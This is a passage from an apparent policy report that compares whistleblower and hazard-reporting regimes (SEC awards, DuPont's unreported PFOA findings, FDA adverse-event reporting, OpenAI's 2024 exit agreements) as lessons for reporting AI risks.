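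Sarbanes-Oxley still protects employees of listed companies, but usually not those of privately owned AI developers, because it mainly covers listed companies and their contractors. An employee of a private developer may be wise to write to the SEC before she tells her manager, even if she would prefer to let the company fix the problem. The ruling thus discourages cautious employees from using the internal channels that Sarbanes-Oxley created.

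SEC rules reduce this pressure slightly. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the date of her internal report. This preserves her priority for an award, but the rule does not protect her if she is fired before she goes to the SEC.

### False tips

Employers worry that rewards encourage resentful employees to make false accusations. Rodrigues (2022) writes that whistleblower protection shields sincere reporters, but that a vengeful former employee can also use it as a weapon. She asks how much whistleblowing is optimal and how a government should separate good claims from malicious ones.

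To discourage false tips, the SEC pays only for tips that lead to a successful case, and it requires anyone seeking an award to sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. It also investigates in private, so it can usually discard a baseless accusation without damaging the accused, and someone who wants to hurt a former boss could do so faster on social media.

Some evidence on rewards comes from outside the SEC. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies sell heavily to the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can keep part of the money recovered. The researchers found no evidence that this stronger incentive led to more frivolous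 lawsuits. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that rewards do not mostly attract liars.

Sorting tips still takes a lot of work. In 2025 two people submitted about 44% of the tips the SEC received through the programme. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year, but staff have to read the submissions first. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, Jarvis (2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is leading to a surge of tips, which may make sorting harder. A small new office for AI safety reports could be overwhelmed by a volume of tips that the SEC can handle.

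### Money and moral motives

Some critics fear that paying for tips undermines the motive to report. An employee who would have reported out of duty may dislike being seen as a bounty hunter, and colleagues or jurors may trust her less if she stands to gain. Two British financial regulators advised against rewards in 2014, partly because they saw no evidence that payments produced more or better disclosures.

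Experiments suggest that the effect of rewards on reporting depends on the case. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used experimental surveys and found that a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong ethical duty to report. When they felt less strongly, a large enough reward helped. In the laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), volunteers decided whether to report a manager's lawbreaking. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out concern about what others would think. Nobody in either study was risking a career, which limits how far the results apply to real employees.

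People can also have both moral and financial motives. Beri and Baker found apparently moral reasons in at least 87% of their 30 cases and financial ones in 27%, though few of these whistleblowers had any chance of a reward. For someone already inclined to report, an award may work less as a bribe than as insurance against losing their income, but it can be too small to make up for that loss. If the authorities collect a penalty only slightly above $1 million, the minimum award is about $100,000. By the figures Ganz and Koch cite, that is well under half the equity a typical Anthropic engineer receives in a year.

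Rewards can also affect when and where people report. An insider who will be paid a percentage of the penalty has a reason to let a fraud grow, which is why the SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay. Debevoise warns that a newer Department of Justice award scheme may also draw employees away from internal channels, because it pays only for misconduct the government does not already know about. Bypassing the company does real harm if it would have fixed the problem quickly, but much less if it would have treated the report as Wells Fargo treated its 700 complaints.

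### Dangers without a violation or a penalty

The SEC can reward a tip only if somebody has violated securities law and the authorities can collect money for it. The AI tester in the opening example may be able to show neither. A securities case becomes possible if her company has told investors that it does not release models that help people build biological weapons, since the ban on securities fraud applies to private companies too. Her results would then be evidence that the statement was false, and the SEC could demand related documents from the company. But the case would be about whether the company had misled investors, so the SEC could win it while the model stayed on sale. The SEC has also shown limited interest in AI-related fraud. By Debevoise's count in March 2026, it had charged only one such case under its current chairman.

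If the tester's report persuades the company to withdraw the model before anyone is hurt, there may be no penalty from which to pay the tester a 30% share. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction, as the SEC does, which requires AI laws with substantial sanctions. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so the maximum penalty for a single violation would not meet the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million. A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum from a public fund for a warning that experts had verified, but it would have to decide how much to pay for preventing a disaster.

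## Chemicals: DuPont's unreported findings and the records that exposed them

American chemicals law makes it illegal for a company to keep certain dangers to itself, but it does not pay people for revealing them. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in force since January 1977, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it learns that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 1981 the chemical company DuPont obtained such information about a substance it used to make Teflon. The EPA learned of it twenty years later, from a lawyer who had represented a cattle farmer.

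### Who must report, and what counts as substantial

The duty applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* says Congress was responding to manufacturers that had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers. Companies have sent more than 20,000 notices since 1977.

The Act requires a company to inform the agency "immediately". In its current guidance, EPA (2003) interprets this as within 30 calendar days, up from 15 working days. Companies should report emergencies, such as a dangerous spill, by telephone as soon as they know of them.

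EPA treats a company as having information once any employee who can appreciate its significance has it, so executives cannot avoid the duty to report by leaving laboratory reports unread. The employee must report too, unless the company has set up an internal procedure and she has used it. Under that procedure, the company should tell her in writing whether it passed her report to EPA. If it did not, it should also remind her that she can go to EPA herself and that section 23 of the Act protects her from retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require companies to respond to people who use their hotlines. Under a rule like section 8(e), the AI tester in the opening example would have a duty to report her results, and her employer would have good reason to tell her what it had done with them.

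Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For cancer or birth defects, EPA gives little weight to exposure, so it is enough that the chemical is on the market. The company may not consider the chemical's usefulness or the cost of restricting it. It also should not wait for proof, since even preliminary results from an unfinished study can be reportable.

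The company makes this judgement first, and EPA can disagree only if it finds out. In 1991 the agency complained that some companies were wrongly discounting tumours and other serious effects in animals after assessing all the evidence themselves. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* explains that the guidance is not binding, although the duty to report is. A company can therefore argue that it read the law differently.

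Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle here than in many industries. A company can mark parts of a notice as confidential, but the Act still allows EPA to publish health and safety data. The Act mainly protects information about how the company makes the chemical and the proportions of a mixture.

### The audit amnesty of 1991

By 1991 EPA wanted reportable studies that companies had left in their files. Companies said the penalties discouraged them from looking, since anything they found would already be late. The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so a single study a year late could in theory cost over $9 million.

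EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) limited penalties for companies that agreed to search their files and hand over every reportable study. A participating company would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million, and would face no further penalty for reporting those studies late. EPA could still pursue it for studies it wrongly left out. At first, participants also had to agree that each study they submitted was a violation, but EPA later let them pay without admitting or denying one.

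Once a company reached the cap, it paid nothing more for further studies. EPA later noted that several companies had paid the full $1 million. Each must have submitted at least 67 late studies, or at least 167 if none involved effects in humans. The companies had gone up to 14 years without submitting these studies, despite the much larger penalties for breaching the ordinary reporting duty.

EPA had similar success with a separate amnesty for companies that had not reported releases of nitrates. According to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, nearly 600 companies audited more than 1,000 facilities and filed over 7,000 new or corrected reports. They paid about $1.4 million in total, or roughly $2,300 each. The reporting rate for nitrates rose from 60% to 98%.

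Like the FAA's waiver for pilots, these amnesties gave up penalties in exchange for information. They work well for companies that are behind on their reporting and want protection from prosecution. However, each company still decides which of its studies are reportable. DuPont joined the 1991 programme that July and settled with EPA under it in October 1996, but EPA still did not receive the company's 1981 findings.

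### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The findings concerned perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which DuPont called C8. From 1951 the company used it at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and released it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. EPA estimated that people take more than four years to clear half of the PFOA they have absorbed.

In *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, Nakayama (2005), the EPA's head of enforcement, set out the agency's case against DuPont. This is the agency's side, and DuPont never admitted liability, but much of the account rests on the company's own documents. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. DuPont maintained that it had already given the agency similar data from animals and the human results merely confirmed them.

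DuPont also tested drinking water near the plant from 1984. According to EPA, the company set itself a guideline in June 1991 of no more than 1 part per billion (ppb) of PFOA in the community's drinking water. Later that month it detected PFOA in a new well 2.7 miles from the plant. It then reviewed its earlier results, which included a sample at 3.9 ppb, and decided it did not need to notify EPA.

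In May 1997 EPA used its authority under the plant's hazardous waste permit to ask DuPont for the "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 blood results. EPA had a legal right to the records but could not tell that the answer was incomplete. It confirmed the omission in 2004, after it had obtained the missing results from another source.

### A farmer's lawsuit

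In 1999 Wilbur Tennant sued DuPont after the deaths of more than a hundred cattle he kept beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill. His lawyer was Robert Bilott, whose firm usually defended chemical companies. Nathaniel Rich tells the story in *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare*, a 2016 article for the New York Times Magazine. Vets chosen by DuPont and EPA had examined the herd and blamed Tennant's poor husbandry. PFOA was not regulated then, so a search for regulated pollutants would have missed it.

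Bilott came across the chemical's name in a letter from DuPont to EPA and requested every document about it in discovery. DuPont refused until a court ordered it to comply in 2000. The company then sent him more than 110,000 pages, including the studies of pregnant workers and the water tests.

On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent EPA copies of the most important papers. DuPont then asked a federal court to stop him from sharing his findings with the government, but the court refused. The papers came from Tennant's case. EPA's memo describes them as the product of a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group, but residents did not file their class action until that August.

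Discovery succeeded where EPA's request had failed partly because Bilott demanded the documents themselves. EPA had asked what DuPont knew, which let DuPont choose what to include. Bilott also had a client who would benefit if he read all 110,000 pages. But the case depended on Tennant having an obvious injury to sue over, his dead cattle. His neighbours had been drinking a few parts per billion of a chemical they had never heard of. They had no such obvious injury, and without the documents from his case they had little reason to suspect DuPont.

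### The complaint and the settlement

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont on 8 July 2004, more than three years after Bilott's letter. Within a month DuPont had new blood results from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 ppb, against a national average of about 5. DuPont did not send these results to EPA either, but Bilott did on 15 September, and the agency filed a second complaint in December. DuPont then delivered 41 boxes of documents during settlement talks. EPA had already seen most of the contents, but it found three animal studies from 1997 that it thought DuPont should have reported.

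The parties settled all eight alleged violations in December 2005. DuPont paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on research into whether its products break down into PFOA and on chemistry projects in local schools. A spokesperson said that DuPont had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

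It was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA* quotes Nakayama as saying it beat the previous record "Not by a little, by a lot". However, the theoretical maximum for the placental data alone was $183.8 million, the sum of the daily penalties from June 1981 to March 2001.

EPA settled for less because it might have lost on two points. If the judge had decided that the missing data did not directly disrupt EPA's work on risks, the agency's own policy would have cut the penalty for the placental data to $6.1 million. If she had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. No judge had ever imposed the full daily penalty for a breach of section 8(e). Given these risks, the settlement looks reasonable as a litigation decision.

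The $16.5 million looks weak as a deterrent. Rich reports that products made with PFOA brought DuPont about $1 billion a year in profit, so the whole sum was worth about six days of profit. This comparison overstates what DuPont gained from silence, because EPA might have let it keep selling the products even if it had reported everything. But EPA's own estimate probably understates the gain by much more. The agency concluded that DuPont's economic benefit from not reporting was much smaller than the penalty, which is hard to explain if its method counted any of the sales that an early warning would have put at risk.

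The residents' lawsuit was a bigger expense. DuPont had set aside $108 million for it and faced up to $235 million more for medical monitoring, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA [US Environmental Protection Agency]*.

### The C8 Science Panel

The settlement with EPA concerned DuPont's failure to report its findings, and nobody had yet established whether PFOA had made the company's neighbours ill. The advocacy group EWG's *EPA PFAS Timeline* records that in 2006 EPA still said it knew of no studies specifically linking current levels of exposure to effects on human health. Any diffuse harm is difficult to trace in individual cases. A doctor could diagnose kidney cancer in someone who had drunk the water, but could not tell whether PFOA had caused it.

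The class action covered about 80,000 people who had drunk contaminated water from six water districts or private wells for at least a year. Under a settlement that a West Virginia judge approved in February 2005, DuPont agreed to pay for water treatment and a health study, and both sides agreed to accept the conclusions of three independent epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel.

For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a connection among class members was more likely than not. If it found one, DuPont would not dispute that PFOA could cause the disease, but each patient would still have to prove that it had caused their own case. If it found none, class members could not bring claims for that disease (West Virginia Record, *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*). Because both sides had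 taken a risk, it was harder for either to dismiss the results afterwards.

In 2005 and 2006, 69,030 people took part in the health study, according to slides from the National Academies. They gave blood, answered questions about their medical histories and received $400 each. The high turnout made it less likely that mostly sick people had volunteered.

A blood test in 2005 could not show how much PFOA someone had absorbed in 1985, or whether the exposure had come before the illness. The researchers therefore had to reconstruct the past:

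1. They took records of how much PFOA the plant had released each year since 1951.
2. They modelled how it had spread through the air, the river and the groundwater into each water supply.
3. They combined this with where each participant had lived and worked and what water they had drunk, to estimate that person's exposure year by year.
4. They checked the estimates against the blood samples, then compared rates of disease among people with higher and lower exposure.

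The company's records could show where PFOA had gone, but finding out whether it had made residents ill also required their medical histories, which could not show how much they had taken in decades earlier. Anyone trying to find out whether a chatbot worsens delusions would face a similar problem, because the developer would have the conversation logs and doctors would have the diagnoses.

Between December 2011 and October 2012, the panel reported probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia. The law firm Cory Watson, which represents plaintiffs, gives the same list. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the panel found no probable link with many other conditions, including stroke, asthma, lupus, and multiple sclerosis.

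The panel also found no probable link with birth defects, which the 1981 results had given reason to worry about. That finding does not justify DuPont's decision to withhold the results. Section 8(e) requires companies to report evidence that reasonably supports a conclusion of risk, so that EPA can order or encourage the research needed to settle the question. Here, that research began 24 years after the blood tests, with money from a private lawsuit.

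### What a duty to notify depends on

A company needs to know when it must report, and EPA weakened its own case over the tap water by leaving this unclear. On 20 June 1991 it suspended the part of its guidance on widespread contamination because companies in the audit programme had questioned what it meant. The legal duty to report still applied, as the agency pointed out at the time. Six days after the suspension, DuPont began to consider whether its water results were reportable.

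EPA took until June 2003 to finish the new guidance. In 1996 it had also promised DuPont not to seek penalties over contamination data that predated the guidance, and DuPont argued that this promise covered the water tests. The judge refused to dismiss the charge but wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreements. EPA valued the charge at about $1 million and accepted that it might recover nothing.

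The 2003 guidance is clearer. For instance, companies need not report contamination at or below certain official safety levels. But PFOA had no official level when DuPont found it in the water, and new hazards often won't have one either. A law could instead require a report whenever a result exceeds a limit the company has set for itself, such as DuPont's 1 ppb. This would suit AI developers that publish their own danger thresholds, but it would also give them a reason to set high thresholds or none at all.

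Someone also has to be able to discover what a company has left out, and DuPont's employees were in the best position to do so. Those who understood the 1981 results may have had a personal duty to report them. If any of them tried, the results still did not reach EPA. Section 23 protected them from retaliation, but it gives employees only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley.

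Workers can also ask for records. Under a 1980 Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule, employees exposed to toxic substances can see their employer's measurements of their exposure and their own medical records. The employer must provide free copies, normally within 15 working days. It must keep exposure records for at least 30 years, and most medical records for 30 years after the employee leaves. Employees can also see studies based on such records, with personal details removed. The rule gives workers evidence that does not depend on their employer's view of what is substantial. But workers have to suspect something before they ask, and the rule gives no rights to neighbours who drink the water.

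A penalty has to be large enough to affect a company's decision to report. EPA received significantly more reports from the industry after it filed its first complaint against DuPont, which suggests that visible enforcement encourages some reporting. The effect on DuPont is less clear, because the company settled another penalty case under the same Act in December 2010. The docket for that case, EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010), includes a list of studies that DuPont itself had classed as reportable under section 8(e). California caps penalties for AI developers at $1 million per violation, less than a tenth of what DuPont paid in 2005.

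In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 residents' claims over diseases on the panel's list. That was roughly 40 times the value of the settlement with EPA. The claims depended on the papers from Tennant's lawsuit and on the panel's research, but a manager deciding in 1981 whether to report the blood results could not have foreseen either.

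## Medicine: harms that show only when reports are pooled

The C8 Science Panel took more than seven years to link PFOA to disease. Drug regulators look for such links all the time, and they often start with short reports from doctors, patients and companies, which take much less work than a study like the panel's. Each report describes someone whom a product may have harmed. A doctor whose patient develops liver failure soon after starting a new drug may have only a suspicion, but an agency that receives similar reports from twenty doctors has reason to investigate.

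### How reports reach the FDA

In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors, nurses and patients can report a suspected harm to the FDA or to the manufacturer, but are generally not required to. A manufacturer that receives such a report about a drug must send it to the FDA.

More people have a duty to report harm from medical devices, such as implants and surgical tools. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, according to the FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting*. Manufacturers and importers must report these and certain malfunctions, according to *MDR single report exemption and ASRs* (2019) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FDA therefore collects mandatory reports from companies as well as running an external channel for doctors and patients.

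A doctor can report a suspected harm to the FDA without showing that the drug caused it, or that anyone broke a law or made a mistake. This standard is much lower than the "substantial and specific danger" in some American whistleblower statutes. The FDA can accept such weak evidence because it uses the reports to decide what to investigate.

The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it began moving them into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time. Companies' reporting duties did not change (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

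A few reports are sometimes enough to reveal a harm. The FDA received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic Zyvox in 2000, and the drug's label now warns of the risk. A single report of paralysis after rib surgery led to a label change for a product that stops bleeding, because the product could swell and press on the spinal cord. These harms were unusual and appeared soon after treatment, so doctors had good reason to suspect the product. A heart attack is much harder to attribute to a drug, since many patients would have had one anyway.

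### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can spot every pattern in millions of reports by reading them. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple statistical aid developed using the United Kingdom's database of suspected drug reactions. The method compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular harm with the same share for other drugs.

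In this invented example, a database holds 400 reports about drug X, 20 of which concern liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 of which concern liver failure.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

Each report belongs in only one cell, even if it lists several drugs or symptoms. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

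PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.05/0.01 = 5

Liver failure's share of the reports about drug X is five times its share of the reports about other drugs. If the shares were equal, the ratio would be 1.

An analyst also needs to know whether chance could explain the difference. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), written for the European Union's database, defines a statistical signal as a drug and a harm with at least three cases, a ratio above 2 and a chi-squared statistic above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated. For drug X it is about 63, so this pair easily qualifies. The agency calls its thresholds empirical. Lower thresholds would catch more real harms but produce more false alarms.

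Most signals turn out to be reactions that doctors already know about. When Evans and his colleagues applied similar thresholds to 15 new drugs with many reports, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. The main benefit of the method is that it leaves specialists a manageable number of signals to investigate.

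### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio does not measure incidence, the share of users who suffer the harm. The 20 reports of liver failure could come from 10,000 users of drug X or from 10 million, and the ratio would be 5 either way. The FDA's database has no count of users, just as NASA's aviation database has no count of all near misses.

Under-reporting does not distort the ratio if it affects all harms from a drug equally. If doctors file only a tenth of the reports they could about drug X, whatever the harm, a and b shrink by the same factor. But press coverage can make people more likely to report one particular harm. If a news story about drug X prompts 20 more reports of liver failure, the ratio rises from 5 to about 9.5, though the drug is no more dangerous. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* warns of such spikes, and of duplicate reports, which can also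 inflate the ratio.

A high ratio also does not prove that a drug caused the harm. A drug for hepatitis might attract many reports of liver failure because its users already have diseased livers. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of possible signals, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that listing a drug does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the harm. If further evaluation confirms the link, the FDA can require a new label or take other action.

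A low ratio doesn't prove that a drug is safe either. In the invented example, suppose doctors also file 4,000 reports of liver failure caused by some other drug. Liver failure then makes up about 4.8% of the reports about other drugs, and the ratio for drug X falls from 5 to 1.04. Drug X is just as harmful as before, but the ratio no longer shows it, an effect statisticians call masking.

The ratio's most serious weakness for detecting diffuse harm is that it depends on somebody suspecting the product. Suppose a million people take a drug, 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug causes 1,000 more. This drug does far more harm than one that causes liver failure in 20 people, but each cardiologist sees only a few extra patients with a familiar condition. If the cardiologists blame age or smoking, they will not file reports, and no calculation on the database can reveal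 the extra 1,000 heart attacks.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

According to a common estimate that The Scientist attributes to experts, people report only about 10% of adverse events. Hospital studies give firmer numbers because researchers first looked for harm in patients' medical records and then checked whether the hospital had recorded it.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), who audits the department's programmes, took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, then doctors reviewed the suspicious cases and identified 302 instances of harm from medical care. The auditors then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported these harms.

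Hospitals responded about 293 of the events, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of these, or 14%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The systems had captured only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The true share could be somewhat higher, because hospitals may have failed to find or hand over some reports after two years.

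Staff reported some kinds of harm much more often than others. They reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of the 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Administrators worried that hospitals would therefore put too much effort into preventing falls, which happen at a single moment, and too little into preventing blood clots, which develop slowly. Some symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

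Administrators thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. If the administrators were right, a ban on retaliation would have helped little, because most of the staff did not realise they had anything to report. But administrators may not know when a nurse has kept quiet out of fear, or may prefer not to tell the auditors.

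HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up covering patients discharged in October 2018, again found that hospitals defined harm narrowly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events in 2023. They had captured 94 (about 35%) and missed 49%, and the auditors could not tell what had happened to the rest.

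The large increase from 14% does not show that staff had become much better at reporting, because the later study also counted harm that hospitals had found by reviewing records or monitoring patients. Those methods accounted for most of the 94.

Outsiders rarely heard about harm even when the hospital knew of it. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and hospitals reported 5 of those 15. They voluntarily reported another 7, so outside bodies received reports of 12 of the 266 events, or under 5%.

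### Alternative summary reporting

Even a full set of reports is of little use to people who cannot see it. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler locked up. These staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major blood vessel. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, and found nothing about the fault. But more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

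The manufacturers had been reporting such malfunctions, but many of their reports did not go into the FDA's public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed in March 2019 that the FDA had exempted some companies from filing individual public reports. Instead, under "alternative summary reporting", they sent the agency periodic spreadsheets that doctors could not see. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. The hidden database had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents of all kinds since 2016.

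The programme had a sensible purpose. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, said it followed scandals over unreported device problems, which had led to criminal penalties for companies. Thousands of reports then arrived each month, many almost identical, for about 15 people to review. A spreadsheet let them look quickly for new problems or a sudden increase in old ones. *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, by Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, dates the programme to 1997 and describes the risks it covered as well known and often already on the label. Companies still had to report deaths individually, although the FDA later made separate exceptions for some deaths.

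But surgeons did not necessarily know about a risk that the FDA knew well. Robert Califf, who led the agency from 2016 to 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. A consultant to device makers said the programme could also help companies' sales, because a representative could show a doctor only the public reports and make a device look safer than a rival's.

Under other exemptions, makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs, could file one public report with a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 patients. Anyone who calculated a PRR from the public database would have counted them as a single case.

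In June 2019 the FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions under alternative summary reporting and published the old data. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the total at more than 6 million reports, while KFF Health News puts it at 5.7 million. More than 350,000 of the reports involved breast implants. The FDA had begun reviewing stapler safety soon after the KFF article and later tightened its oversight of staplers. The agency had held the manufacturers' reports for years, so the lack of public scrutiny probably delayed action as well as leaving surgeons uninformed.

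When a manufacturer loses an exemption from public reporting, the resulting rise in public reports can make its product seem to have become more dangerous. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it had lost its exemption.

Companies may still summarise many malfunctions, but the summaries must be public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. Report quality remains a problem. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that researchers found the FDA had accepted "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information from some companies, leaving at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted.

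### Conditions for detecting diffuse harm

To pool reports, people have to describe the same harm in the same way. The FDA has standard forms for professionals, consumers and companies, and another federal agency publishes common definitions for hospitals. But a form does not help if staff disagree about which events to report. In 2012 the inspector general recommended creating a list of potentially reportable events, and the responsible agencies agreed. They also agreed to the follow-up report's recommendation for a shared classification of harm, but the inspector general still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

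To work out how common a harm is, an analyst also needs the number of people exposed, harmed or not. In the United States, insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and health systems each hold part of the data on who takes which drug. Since 2012, the FDA has been working on a system that would use a unique code on each medical device's label to search routine care records for problems. It could compare patients who had a device with patients who did not, even if no doctor suspected the device. For harm from chatbots, the developer would have to supply the number of users exposed.

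A reporting system needs many reporters who see different parts of the problem. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study, mostly after noticing something during ordinary care. But a ward nurse cannot see a blood clot that forms after the patient goes home. The patient or a family doctor can notice it, which is a good reason to accept reports from outside the organisation.

Finally, someone must be able to examine all the reports together and have the time and independence to pursue what they find. The FDA had access to both stapler databases but too few reviewers to read every report, while the surgeons and engineers who might have helped could see only one of them. When reports are public, a harm that one agency has already filed under known risks is less likely to go unnoticed. The FDA also plans to use AEMS to manage submissions from whistleblowers, which could help it compare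 a company's reports with what employees say the company left out.

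## OpenAI's exit agreements and the companies' internal channels since 2024

Many of the hospital staff who left harm unreported did not realise they had anything to report. Some people leaving OpenAI in early 2024 knew what worried them about the company, but its exit agreements would have barred them for life from criticising it.

### The exit papers and the Right to Warn letter

A departing OpenAI employee had to sign the exit agreement or give up her vested equity, the part of her stake that she had already earned. After signing, she could not, for instance, write an article calling one of OpenAI's published safety reports inadequate.

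Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the company's exit agreement, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to leave the provisions out of future contracts. It changed course because of the publicity, and LawAI points out that the law allowing such agreements has not changed.

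On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted in full, asked AI companies for four commitments:

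1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
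4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most demanding for a company because it would protect some leaks. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before leaking.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. It had opened the hotline that April. The hotline met only part of the second demand because reports went to OpenAI's own staff, not to a regulator or an independent body.

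One disclosure from this period suggests the kind of incident the agreements could have kept hidden. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft's search engine Bing had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions.

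Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's NDAs broke securities laws and the SEC's rule against impeding tips. OpenAI has since removed the exit policy, as The Information notes. The SEC investigates in private, and no outcome of the complaint is publicly known. Removing the policy would not necessarily have ended the matter, since the SEC penalised KBR for the wording of a statement that KBR had never tried to enforce.

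### What still binds an employee

OpenAI gave up the power to cancel vested equity but kept its confidentiality agreements. In a statement about its latest reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It gave national security as a reason for this restriction.

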